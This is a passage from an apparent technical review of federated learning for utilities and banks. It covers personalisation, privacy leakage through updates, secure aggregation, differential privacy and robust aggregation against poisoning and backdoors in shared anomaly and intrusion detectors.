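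Thwe and colleagues measured this effect by dividing 7.71 gigabytes of simulated and public traffic among 27 simulated substations. A model trained on the pooled data reached an F1 score of 96.2%. Federated training reached 88% when every substation had a representative mix of all the traffic, and 54.6% when each had normal traffic and only two types of attack.

Accuracy barely reflected the damage, dropping only from 97.6% for the pooled model to 95.6% for the worst federated one, presumably because most packets were harmless. The paper's abstract gives only the 97.5% accuracy from the test in which all substations had similar data. It has no figures for substations that trained alone, so a grid operator can't tell from it whether joining would help.

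Two choices in the experiment may have made the drop worse. Each substation made ten passes over its data in every round, which encourages drift. An operator with a good connection could train for less time in each round and average more often than a phone can. Each substation also compressed its own data separately before training, so the same input to the shared network may have represented different things at different substations.

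### Sharing part of a model, or sharing with similar plants

In a personalised model, participants share some parameters and keep others local. The three water companies could average everything except the pump rate. Each would then benefit from the others' data on shared features such as sensor noise, and keep the right rate for its own pump. In a network with millions of parameters, nobody can identify the pump rate, so designers choose which layers to share and which to keep local. Ghosh and Mittal (2025), who studied the maintenance of substations across different utilities, got their best result, an F-score of 0.88, with a method called FedBN. Each participant keeps its own copy of the layers that rescale values inside the network, and these layers absorb differences such as a higher typical load.

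*Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (2026) shares some layers among all participants and others only within a region. The table gives F1 scores for sorting traffic into eight classes.

| Test traffic | Trained alone | Federated averaging | Personalised | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Other participants' | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.980 |

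A participant did better on its own traffic by training alone than by joining ordinary federated averaging. The shared model did better on traffic from elsewhere, which matters if attacks that have hit others are likely to reach this participant next. The personalised model nearly matched local training on the participant's own traffic, and closed about half the gap between local training and the shared model on traffic from elsewhere. The published scores for federated and pooled training on traffic from elsewhere agree to four decimal places on all five measures. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set may be a copying error.

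Clustering sorts participants into groups with similar data and trains one model for each group. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) explores this for smart meters, whose owners use electricity at very different times. If the two smaller water companies formed a group, their shared pump rate would be 0.35. The smallest company would be off by 0.15 instead of 0.36, and the largest would have the right rate but would train alone. Every split leaves less data per model, and the coordinator has to learn something about the participants to sort them.

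*Initialization Is Critical* (2026) addresses differences in electricity load between participants by choosing a suitable starting model. A simpler measure, which works with any anomaly detector, is to let each plant set its own alarm threshold after training.

### What an update gives away

An update can expose a plant's data without a sophisticated attack. In the example, the smallest company's value of 0.2 is its pump rate, so the coordinator can read the rate directly.

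Updates can also reveal single records. Suppose a model predicts flow from a tank level x as wx + b, and a participant trains it on one record, where the prediction is off by e. Training to reduce the squared error changes w and b in proportion to their gradients, 2ex and 2e. A coordinator who receives these gradients, say 100 and 0.2, can divide the first by the second to get the level, 500 millimetres. McMahan and colleagues similarly warned in a 2016 footnote that in a simple model that counts words, the parameters that change show exactly which words someone typed.

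Deep networks usually require a search instead of a division. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues described one in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker knows the model and has a gradient g that a participant sent. The attacker makes up a random record x′ with a label y′, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts both to minimise

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

When the two gradients match closely, the invented record usually resembles the real one. Zhu and colleagues recovered sentences, and photographs almost pixel by pixel, from updates based on a few records. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), later attacks used knowledge of what natural images look like, handled larger batches, and combined information leaked over several rounds.

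More recent work suggests the danger is narrower than these demonstrations implied. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules but studies everything it receives. It concludes that rebuilding images from updates "appears improbable" with modern networks tuned for performance, even when an update comes from a single image. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which supplies federated-learning software, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

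Their result concerns photographs, so it doesn't settle whether a water plant's data could be rebuilt. A state with 51 sensor and actuator values is much smaller than a photograph and may be easier to rebuild. Liam Fowl and colleagues showed in *Robbing the Fed* (2021) that a server can also make participants' updates contain exact copies of their data by secretly altering the model before sending it out. An attacker may not need whole records. It could be enough to learn that one plant's updates changed abruptly in a week when it claimed to be running normally.

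### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator, which needs only their sum. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017.

Suppose companies A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, that one company adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 3, and B and C choose 6.

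| Company | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 10 + 3 | 18 |
| B | 7 | − 10 + 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | − 3 − 6 | −5 |

The coordinator adds 18, 3 and −5 and gets 16, the same as 5 + 7 + 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In real systems, the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks completely random. For a weighted average, each company multiplies its value by its number of records before masking it. The water companies would mask 200, 1,200 and 4,200, and the coordinator would divide the sum of 5,600 by the total of 10,000 records to get 0.56.

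If C loses its connection after the companies set their masks, its masks no longer cancel. The protocol therefore has the companies give each other fragments of their secrets in advance, so that those still connected can remove the leftover masks.

The protection is weak with only three participants. If A and B share their values, they can subtract their total of 12 from the published sum and learn that C's value is 4. Such collusion is unlikely among thousands of phones, but a group of utilities may have only a few members, and two of them may belong to the same parent company. The masks also prevent the coordinator from checking whether a participant has sent a harmful update.

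### Limiting what one record can change

Secure aggregation protects the updates, but the finished model can still reveal something about the data behind it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a limit on this. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

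P stands for probability, ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0. If a result would have a 10% chance without a particular record, its chance with the record is at most about 27%. Someone who sees the result therefore can't be sure whether the record was included. With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 11%.

To meet the condition, a program limits how much one record can change the result and then adds random noise. For the simplest kind of noise, the typical size is the largest change one record could cause, divided by ε. If 10,000 records each contribute a value between 0 and 1 to an average, one record can change that average by at most 0.0001. With ε at 1, the noise is also about 0.0001, which barely affects a shared average of 0.56.

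But this protects only one record, and a company's secret is seldom in one record. The pump rate shows in every second of pumping, so hiding one second does not hide the rate. The companies could instead define the data sets to differ in one whole participant, so that the noise hides everything a participant contributes. With three participants and equal weights, one participant can move the average by a third, so the noise is about 0.33. The shared value might then come out as 0.2 or 0.9, which would make the model useless. A phone company with 10,000 participants could offer the same protection with noise of 0.0001. Differential privacy for whole organisations therefore reduces accuracy most when there are few participants, which is the, situation in which infrastructure operators would want to use it.

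Training also releases a new average in every round, and under the simplest accounting the ε values of all the rounds add up. To keep the total at 1 over 25 rounds, each round can have an ε of only 0.04, which takes 25 times as much noise as a single round with an ε of 1. Better accounting reduces the extra noise needed, but doesn't eliminate it.

Studies that leave out such noise therefore report best-case accuracy. In *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems*, Milasheuski, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) removed the differential-privacy step from one of the methods they compared, to make the comparison fair, and left the step's effect on accuracy for future work.

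### Training alone, together and on pooled data

To judge federated learning, a company needs to compare its score with the scores from training alone and from training on pooled data, all on the same test. The first comparison shows what the company gains from having partners, and the second shows what it loses by keeping the data separate. Milasheuski and colleagues report all three scores for anomaly detectors, using the SWaT recording and ARAMIS, a benchmark of machine components that wear out. The table gives the F1 scores of their best model, an autoencoder. In the partial-sharing version, participants share only the half of the network that compresses the readings.

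| Data | Trained alone | Partly shared | Fully shared | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARAMIS | 0.751 | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.951 |
| SWaT | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.894 |

Federated training achieved 87% of the gain expected from pooling data on ARAMIS and 72% on SWaT. Sharing only half of the network halved the amount of data sent but performed slightly worse here than sharing all of it. For another type of model, sharing only the other half performed slightly better than sharing everything. The gain on ARAMIS was large partly because the experiment gave each participant only 30 normal runs to train on.

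Other predictions about equipment show a similar pattern. In *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026), which predicts engine failures, federated training beat the average of separately trained models on all four data sets and all four measures. Its results against pooled training varied with the data set. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) used federated training to predict the yield of three chemical plants, and cut the squared error by about 63%, 78% and 50% compared with training each plant's model alone. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, and the typical error fell by roughly 39%, 53% and 29%. The plant that gained most had little data of its own.

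Results for intrusion detection are more mixed. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) tested whether a model trained on one type of attack could recognise another, which is close to what a company hopes to gain from partners. This worked for 13 pairs of attacks with pooled training but only 5 with federated training. The federated figure rose to 22 after the researchers resampled each participant's data to balance rare and common traffic. Resampling may be a good remedy, but it accounts for the improvement and might also help pooled training.

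Federated forecasting is easier to judge than intrusion detection, because grid companies can check a shared forecast against their meter readings. *On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning* (2026) compares pooled and federated forecasts on data from real charging stations, and measures both their accuracy and the energy used in training.

### One plant cut into five

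The SWaT figures come from one plant, not five water companies. Milasheuski and colleagues cut the plant's recording into five consecutive stretches and treated each as a participant, so all five had the same tanks, pumps and sensors and differed only in the days their data covered. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* likewise cut one plant's record of normal operation into ten pieces, but it states that this models one utility with several sites of the same design. Such a utility could usually pool its data on one computer. Thwe and colleagues also simulated the substations of a single operator, although their method is meant for many operators in different countries. The ARAMIS participants were more varied, because the researchers separated them by system and type of wear.

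These shortcuts exist because a coordinator can average two networks only if their parameters are arranged in the same way. SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, while the WADI distribution system has 127 monitored channels, so their detectors have input layers of different sizes. Even if two plants had 51 signals each, the seventh signal might be a tank level at one plant and a pump at the other. Real utilities would first have to agree on a common list of signals, and many would have some that didn't fit the list. Network traffic is easier to handle because two companies that use the same protocol produce packets in the same format.

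Federated learning would probably perform worse across plants that differ in design than in experiments that split one recording among the participants. Those experiments still show that averaging the participants' models works and that a participant with little data can gain from others like it. That may be enough evidence for a company that runs twenty nearly identical pumping stations under different local owners.

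### Pilots and products

The documented cases of utilities training a model together appear to be research projects and laboratory trials. AI Sweden's *Future electricity grids created with federated machine learning* describes a project for Swedish network companies that ran from October 2024 to October 2025. Small companies have too little data to forecast how customers' demand will change, and security and confidentiality rules restrict sharing. The project was at an early stage, aiming for a prototype model, standard load profiles for a limited number of customers, and a proposal for a common data format. In the United States, *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, tested the method on simulators connected to real hardware. The same work mentions auto-complete on phones as an existing use, but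 in that case one company controls the software on every device.

Banks have gone further, although they share the utilities' reluctance to exchange data. Criminals often move money through several banks. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 financial institutions. Google Cloud, a partner in the trial, describes a design in which each bank trains a copy of Swift's existing model on its own transactions and a secure aggregation protocol combines the updates. Swift reports that the shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, but the trial used ten million artificial transactions, and the announcement gives neither the detection rates nor the number of false alarms. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

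The closest example to routine use is a commercial product from Feedzai (2026), which sells fraud-detection software. In June 2026, it began offering banks of all sizes a risk score based on transactions across its network of customers. Feedzai describes the system as federated and says that no raw customer data leave a bank. It says banks share "aggregated risk signals", which could mean something looser than averaging models. Feedzai claims that the score detects four times as much fraud with half as many alerts, but this is in comparison with traditional rules. A bank that already has its own machine-learning model would need a comparison with that model.

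Banks can also make such a comparison more easily than utilities. Customers report stolen money, so a bank soon learns which payments it should have stopped and can measure whether the shared score works better than its own.

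## Can a shared model survive a dishonest participant?

A utility that trains a model with others depends on every member's honesty and computer security. The coordinator receives updates but never sees the records behind them. If intruders take over one utility's training computer, they can send any update they like, and the next round spreads its effects to everyone else. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a participant that may send anything, including an honest one whose equipment has failed and produces nonsense.

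Federated averaging gives no protection against this. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Peva Blanchard and colleagues that no weighted sum of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. Whatever the weights, an attacker who can estimate the other updates can choose its own to produce the total it wants. The usual weights make this worse because the coordinator has to trust the data size each participant reports. If the smallest of the three water companies claimed 91,000 records instead of 1,000, its weight would rise from 10% to 91%.

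### Lower accuracy or a hidden gap

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can poison a shared model. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a participant's records and lets training run as usual, while in model poisoning the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning can do more damage but requires control of the training software, whereas data poisoning may require only false sensor readings.

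An untargeted attack aims to make the model less accurate on every kind of input. A large drop would be obvious, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a loss of a few percentage points can go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

A backdoor leaves the model accurate except on inputs that contain a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker. Researchers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, which *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) defines as the share of inputs with the trigger that the model labels as the attacker wants. Ordinary test data contain no triggers, so the model's test scores look normal. Even if 0.1% of the test inputs contained the trigger, the backdoor would lower accuracy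 by at most 0.1 percentage points.

An anomaly detector learns without labels, so the equivalent attack is simpler. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, dishonest plants add readings from an attack to their recordings of normal operation. The shared detector learns to reproduce those readings too, so it raises no alarm at any plant when the real attack comes. In the tank example, the detector would treat a level that stays still while the inlet valve is open as normal. Expelling the dishonest plant may not help, since *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes backdoors that keep working after the attacker stops taking part.

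### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five utilities each send an update for one parameter. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, which average 1.05. The fifth is compromised and sends −10. The mean of all five is −1.16, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of outliers:

- The median is the middle value, here 1.0.
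- The trimmed mean leaves out equal numbers of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without −10 and 1.2, the average is 1.0.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the one update that is closest to its neighbours.

For Krum, the coordinator adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − c − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and c is the number it expects to be dishonest. It then uses the update with the lowest total. With n = 5 and c = 1, it counts two neighbours for each update. The totals are 0.02 for both 1.0 and 1.1, 0.05 for both 0.9 and 1.2, and about 240 for −10, so the coordinator uses either 1.0 or 1.1. In a real network, the coordinator takes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates. A variant called multi-Krum averages several updates with low totals instead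 of using one.

These rules need enough honest participants. The median needs an honest majority. Krum's guarantee holds only if fewer than (n − 2)/2 of the n participants are dishonest, so it covers at most three dishonest participants out of ten, one out of five and none out of four.

Norm bounding is simpler. The coordinator shrinks every update that exceeds a size limit and then averages as usual. With a limit of 1.5, the −10 becomes −1.5 and the mean is 0.54. That is still well below 1.05, but the limit caps the damage a single update can do.

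A competent attacker would not send −10. Whatever the fifth utility sends, the median stays between the two middle honest values, 1.0 and 1.1, so the attacker can choose any result in that range. If the honest values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.7. The attacker has more room when the honest utilities' values differ more.

### An honest plant that looks dishonest

Suppose the fifth utility is honest but unusual, perhaps the only one that treats seawater, and sends 3.0 instead of −10. The mean is 1.44. The trimmed mean is 1.1, as it would be for any value above 1.2, so the group learns almost nothing from this plant. Norm bounding at 1.5 gives 1.14, which retains a little of the plant's influence.

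No rule that uses only the submitted numbers can fix this. The coordinator sees 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. If the fifth utility is honest, the right answer is 1.44, the mean of all five. If it is dishonest, the right answer is 1.05, the mean of the other four. The rule must give the same answer in both cases because the numbers are the same, so in at least one case it will be off by at least 0.195.

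*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a general version of this argument. In the worst case, no method can reduce the error below a level proportional to δζ², however long training runs. δ is the share of dishonest participants, and ζ² measures how far the honest participants' updates differ from their average.

They also tested the rules on handwritten digits. In the table, "unlike data" means that different participants hold different digits. The first two columns of results come from a test with 20 honest participants in which some digits were much rarer than others. The last column comes from a test in which five of 25 participants were dishonest and copied one honest participant's updates, which no rule can recognise as false.

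| Rule | Accuracy, similar data, no attacker | Accuracy, unlike data, no attacker | Accuracy, unlike data, five copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

With no attacker, the median was 17 points less accurate when participants held different kinds of data than when their data was similar, because the model learned only the most common digits. For a group of utilities, the rare digits would be the equivalent of rare operating conditions, and learning about those is a main reason to join. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result away from a starting guess, did much better, but someone has to choose a suitable limit.

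Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, puts participants into small random groups, averages each group's updates and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% without attackers and from 64.3% to 78.6% against copying. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing is not guaranteed to make updates more alike in every round, and that it can multiply the dishonest share by the group size. If three of ten utilities are dishonest, random pairing may put them in three different pairs, giving them control of three of the five averages.

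The proof has one exception. If a single model is flexible enough to fit everyone's data, the honest updates all shrink towards zero as training ends, so an attacker's updates stand out. A single pump rate can't fit the data from all three water companies, but a large neural network might.

### How large a share can an attacker control?

Robust rules can also fail against attackers who know how they work. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 participants, 20 of whom were compromised. The attacker knew the rule but saw only the data and models of those 20. It designed the updates they sent to push the shared model away from the direction it would otherwise take. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 11% to 75% with Krum, from 6% to 28% with the median and from 6% to 14% with the trimmed mean. On microscope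 images of tissue, the trimmed mean's error rate rose from 17% to 69%. The attacks became effective once the attacker controlled more than 10% to 15% of the participants.

Shejwalkar and colleagues replied that such shares are unrealistic, since an attacker with 25% of the phones that run Google's keyboard would control 250 million devices. They consider 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In their simulations, robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings even with 1% of participants compromised, and norm bounding, which takes little computation, worked about as well as the elaborate rules. Their evidence for plain averaging is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the damage from model poisoning by 0.01% of participants. In the introduction, accuracy on handwritten characters falls from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in the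 results section the loss is about 2 points. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in the answer but also knew how such systems run.

Much of the safety they found comes from selecting phones at random. They simulated 34,000 phones for the handwriting task and used 50 in each round. If 0.01% of the phones are compromised, that is three or four, and only about one round in 200 includes any of them.

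### Ten utilities instead of a million phones

In a consortium of ten utilities, every member takes part in every round, so one compromised member makes up 10% of the participants and two make up 20%, the share Fang and colleagues assumed. But their attacks worked somewhat less well with fewer participants, which is an advantage for a small consortium.

Shejwalkar and colleagues judged model poisoning impractical in groups of up to 100 organisations, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside a company for a long time. In their test, data poisoning had no effect on such groups even with plain averaging. But the false data came from a small share of the organisations' customers, so honest data greatly outweighed them. A water company's data come from its own sensors, and an intruder in the control network could falsify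 a large part of them.

The argument about how long an attacker must stay inside a network is also weaker for industry than for banks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites figures from the security company Dragos, which counted 119 ransomware groups active against industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 the year before, and found that they spent an average of 42 days inside operational networks. If the consortium trains once a week, an average stay would span six training rounds.

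In Christopher's survey, 22% of respondents reported an incident in their industrial systems within a year. If ten utilities each faced that risk independently, the chance of at least one incident among them in a given year would be 92%. Most incidents would never reach the computer that trains the model, so the chance of poisoning is far lower. But the risks are not fully independent. If one contractor maintains the training software at three of the utilities, a single break-in could give an attacker control of three of the ten sets of updates to the shared model.

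A consortium should therefore plan for the share of attackers that Fang and colleagues assumed, and use the contracts and professional maintenance that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe to make a break-in less likely. It should also worry more about backdoors than about general loss of accuracy, because an intruder who plans sabotage gains little from a detector that is obviously broken. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments, but they acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabelling can insert one despite leading defences.

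### Poisoning tests on intrusion detection

In recent tests on network traffic, defences again protected well against crude attacks but poorly against backdoors. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites with differing data, using public traffic from industrial devices in 15 classes. Without an attack, federated averaging reached a macro-F1 of 0.706. When dishonest sites sent the reverse of their honest updates, the score fell to 0.091.

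The paper's own method compares each update with one that the coordinators calculate from a small, clean dataset, and rejects updates that are too large or point too far in the wrong direction. It held macro-F1 at 0.696 against the same attack. When attackers controlled 30% of the sites and adapted to the defence, the method scored 0.641, while averaging scored only 0.046. Multi-Krum scored higher, at about 0.69, but it systematically excluded honest sites with unusual traffic.

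This method's loose size limit allows updates up to 3.5 times as long as the reference update, so three dishonest sites out of ten could together shift the average by 1.05 times the reference length (3 × 3.5 / 10). Honest updates were typically about 1.2 times the reference length, so the other seven sites would contribute at most about 0.85. Without the check on direction, the attackers could therefore cancel a whole round. An optional step that cuts every accepted update to the reference length reduces the attackers' maximum shift from 1.05 to 0.3.

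The method needs the clean data set. When the researchers instead used the previous round's shared update as the reference, an adaptive attacker gradually took control of it and drove macro-F1 to 0.012. A consortium also has to find clean data that represent all its plants, since a reference from nine ordinary plants would still make the seawater plant look suspicious. Backdoors passed the filter even when the reference came from clean data.

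Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, examined backdoors on three sets of network traffic. How well the defences worked depended on the trigger's size, meaning how much it changed the traffic's features. With a small trigger, the best defence cut the attack success rate from 0.40 to 0.10. With a trigger four times as large, the rate was close to 1.0 whatever the defence. They also tried a check that was given the attacker's trigger in advance, and it lowered the rate from 0.49 to 0.12. They argue that much earlier success relied on knowing the trigger, which no real defender can count on. A large trigger might be easier to spot in the traffic, but that requires a separate detector.

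In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) had one of three participants reverse 60% of its training labels. That participant's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the shared model stayed accurate without any defence. However, the coordinator pooled decision trees from all three participants instead of averaging parameters, so the result doesn't carry over to federated averaging. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) compares its defence with an unprotected model at a fixed attack rate of 50%, so it offers little evidence about a consortium with one intruder.

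### Checking the data behind an update

Robust rules examine updates, but an update trained on fabricated sensor readings can look ordinary. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* therefore checks each plant's training data against physical relations, such as the balance of water in and out, that it tested on recorded attacks. Each plant uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that its data satisfy these relations without revealing the data. If the proof fails, the coordinator excludes that plant from the round.

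Three of the experiment's ten participants were dishonest and tried to make the shared detector miss particular attacks. The researchers assumed that these three knew the relations and adjusted their false data to satisfy them. The check still prevented 78% of the loss in recall for the targeted attacks, on average over five aggregation rules, although the uncertainty is wide (57% to 97%). It rejected none of 25 honest data sets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the honest participants at each test site came from one plant and shared the same physics.

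The physical check complements robust aggregation. Four of the seven aggregation rules tested accepted between 73% and 100% of the physically impossible data, while the physical check let through every attack that altered only the update. The check also relies on a plant training on the data it has proved to be sound, but a dishonest plant could submit proof for honest records and train on others. Proving the whole training process would prevent this, but currently takes far too much computation.

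### Identity, audit and ledgers

An attacker who can enrol enough fake participants can defeat any robust rule that relies on an honest majority. A consortium of ten utilities with contracts and signed messages can prevent this more easily than an app that anyone can install, because it can know who its members are. Software that looks for fake participants is a weaker defence. FoolsGold, for example, penalises groups whose updates resemble each other over many rounds. It assumes that honest participants differ more, which would not hold for nearly identical pumping stations.

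Auditing means checking how each participant's updates affect the model. Fang and colleagues had the coordinator discard updates that increased the model's loss on a test set. This worked against attacks designed for the trimmed mean, a rule for combining updates, but not against those designed for Krum, another such rule. Another approach scores each participant by how much worse the model is without it. Pejo found that participants who improve accuracy can have no effect on the model's resistance to deliberate changes, or can even reduce it, so one score isn't enough. Pejo also cites evidence that poisoned data can be used to manipulate the scores.

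Members may also want to audit the coordinator. In Aljumaily and colleagues' design, each site splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers, which must not collude. The servers publish enough information for anyone to verify that they included every accepted update. The audit can't show whether the servers accepted the right updates. The researchers also simulated several of the cryptographic components as if they worked perfectly.

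A blockchain is a ledger shared by many parties. Each new record includes a short code calculated from the previous one, so altering an old record breaks the match with everything after it. A ledger can therefore establish which update a utility sent and when, but it records poisoned updates the same way it records honest ones.

García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Federated Chain*, try to make the ledger an active defence. They divide the participants into pools that each train a candidate model. The network tests the candidates, adds the best one to the ledger and discards the others. If ten utilities form five pools of two and three utilities are dishonest, at least two pools contain only honest members. But each round's winner then learns from only two utilities, and a model with a backdoor may win because it is just as accurate. The framework allows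 other ways of scoring the candidates. However, the experiments covered only image classification, and utilities would first have to agree on a public test set.

For ten utilities that know each other, signed updates and a log that every member copies would provide most of what a blockchain offers. The log is most useful after someone discovers a break-in, because the other utilities can check which rounds the compromised one took part in and return to the last model saved before the intruders arrived. If the utilities train weekly and the intruders stayed for 42 days, they would lose about six rounds of work.

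## Do robustness, explanation and federated training help or hinder one another?

Utilities that want robustness, explanation and federated training have to apply all three to the same model, and each affects how well the others work. The sharpest conflict is between secure aggregation, which hides each utility's update from the coordinator, and robust aggregation rules, which compare updates to find dishonest ones. Other combinations are helpful. For example, limiting how far one participant can change the model improves both privacy and robustness.

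### Checking updates that nobody can see

Suppose again that five utilities send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −10 for one parameter. The median resists the false value, but the coordinator has to see the five numbers to find it. With secure aggregation, the coordinator receives five random-looking numbers that add up to −5.8. It can divide by five to get the mean, −1.16, but it can't tell whether one utility caused that result, or which one.

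One solution is for each utility to prove that its hidden update is below a size limit. It can do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which plants used in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* to show that their data obeyed physical laws. With a limit of 1.5, the dishonest utility cannot produce a valid proof for −10, so it must send an update no lower than −1.5 or drop out. This gives the same protection as norm bounding without revealing any update.

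Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built such a system in *EIFFeL* (2021). With 100 participants, 10 of them dishonest, it trained a classifier of handwritten digits as accurately as if there had been no attack. Each round took 2.4 seconds. A larger model would take longer, and the participants have to help check each other's proofs, but utilities that train once a week could use a much slower method.

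Such proofs suit rules that check each update by itself, such as a size limit. They are not enough for the median and Krum, which compare updates with each other. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, by Jinhyun So, Başak Güler and Salman Avestimehr (2020), participants jointly calculate the distances between their hidden updates and reveal only those distances, which the coordinator can use to pick updates much as Krum does. But the distances would still reveal an abrupt change at one plant.

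Encryption can also make poisoned gradients harder to detect. In *CoEvolution*, Makris, Fournaris and colleagues (2025) describe an EU research project that plans to let nearby devices average their gradients with partial homomorphic encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. They prefer it to differential privacy, which makes the shared gradients less useful. Encryption adds no noise, but the devices would still need a way to check the gradients it hides.

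### Groups small enough to inspect

Another option is to sort the participants into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply the robust rule to the group totals. Raj Kiriti Velicheti and colleagues proposed this in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021). It takes little extra computation, but a small consortium has to give up some robustness or some privacy.

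Suppose two of ten utilities are compromised. If the utilities are split into groups of two, the coordinator receives five totals, of which at most two are false, so the median still has an honest majority. If they are split into groups of five, the coordinator receives only two totals. With random assignment, there is a 5 in 9 chance that the compromised utilities land in different groups and make both totals false. Otherwise only one total is false, but the coordinator can't tell which. Three groups are hardly better, because two of the three totals can be false.

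Groups of two preserve robustness but protect individual updates poorly. A utility that learns its pair's total can subtract its own update to get its partner's. The coordinator can also estimate individual updates by combining totals from rounds with different pairings. If A and B add up to 12, A and C to 9, and B and C to 11, then A's value is (12 + 9 − 11) / 2 = 5. This is exact only if the updates stay the same between rounds. In practice they change, but late in training they may change very little.

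The conflict eases as the number of participants grows. A thousand phones in groups of ten give the coordinator 100 totals, and ten compromised phones can spoil at most ten of them. Infrastructure consortia have too few members for grouping to work well, so size proofs look more promising for them.

### Limits that protect and training that exposes

Differential privacy can help against poisoning because it limits how much any one participant, including a dishonest one, can affect the result. Suppose the limit covers whole participants, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a harmful result such as a working backdoor would have a 1% chance if everyone were honest. Each dishonest participant can multiply that chance by at most e, so it is at most 2.7% with one, 7.4% with two and 20% with three.

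Adding noise works only if someone shrinks oversized updates first. With secure aggregation, only the participant can shrink its update, and a dishonest participant will not do so unless it has to prove the update's size. The noise also reduces accuracy most in small groups.

Training a model to resist evasion attacks can make its training data less private. Adversarial training fits the model more closely to the regions around its training records than to those around other records. An outsider can use the difference to guess whether a record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that attackers' advantage over random guessing was up to 4.5 times as large for adversarially trained image classifiers as for ordinary ones.

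### What an explanation gives away about the data

Explanations can make membership inference easier. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick, 2021) tested this with feature attributions that come from a model's gradients. A model's predictions tend to be more confident on records it trained on. Small changes to such a record hardly change its score, so the gradients are small and the attributions vary little. The attributions vary more for records close to the boundary between two classes. An attacker can therefore calculate the variance of a record's attributions and, if it is low, guess that the model trained on that record.

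The researchers found that gradient-based explanations can leak significant information about individual records. They also examined explanations based on altered copies of an input, such as LIME's, and described a trade-off between privacy and explanation quality.

How much this matters to a utility depends on the record. A utility has little reason to hide that a detector trained on a second of ordinary pumping data, but a security team's log of an intrusion is more sensitive. Someone who obtained a copy of the log could test whether the consortium's model had trained on it. If it had, they would learn that one of the members had suffered the break-in, even if that member had not yet told anyone.

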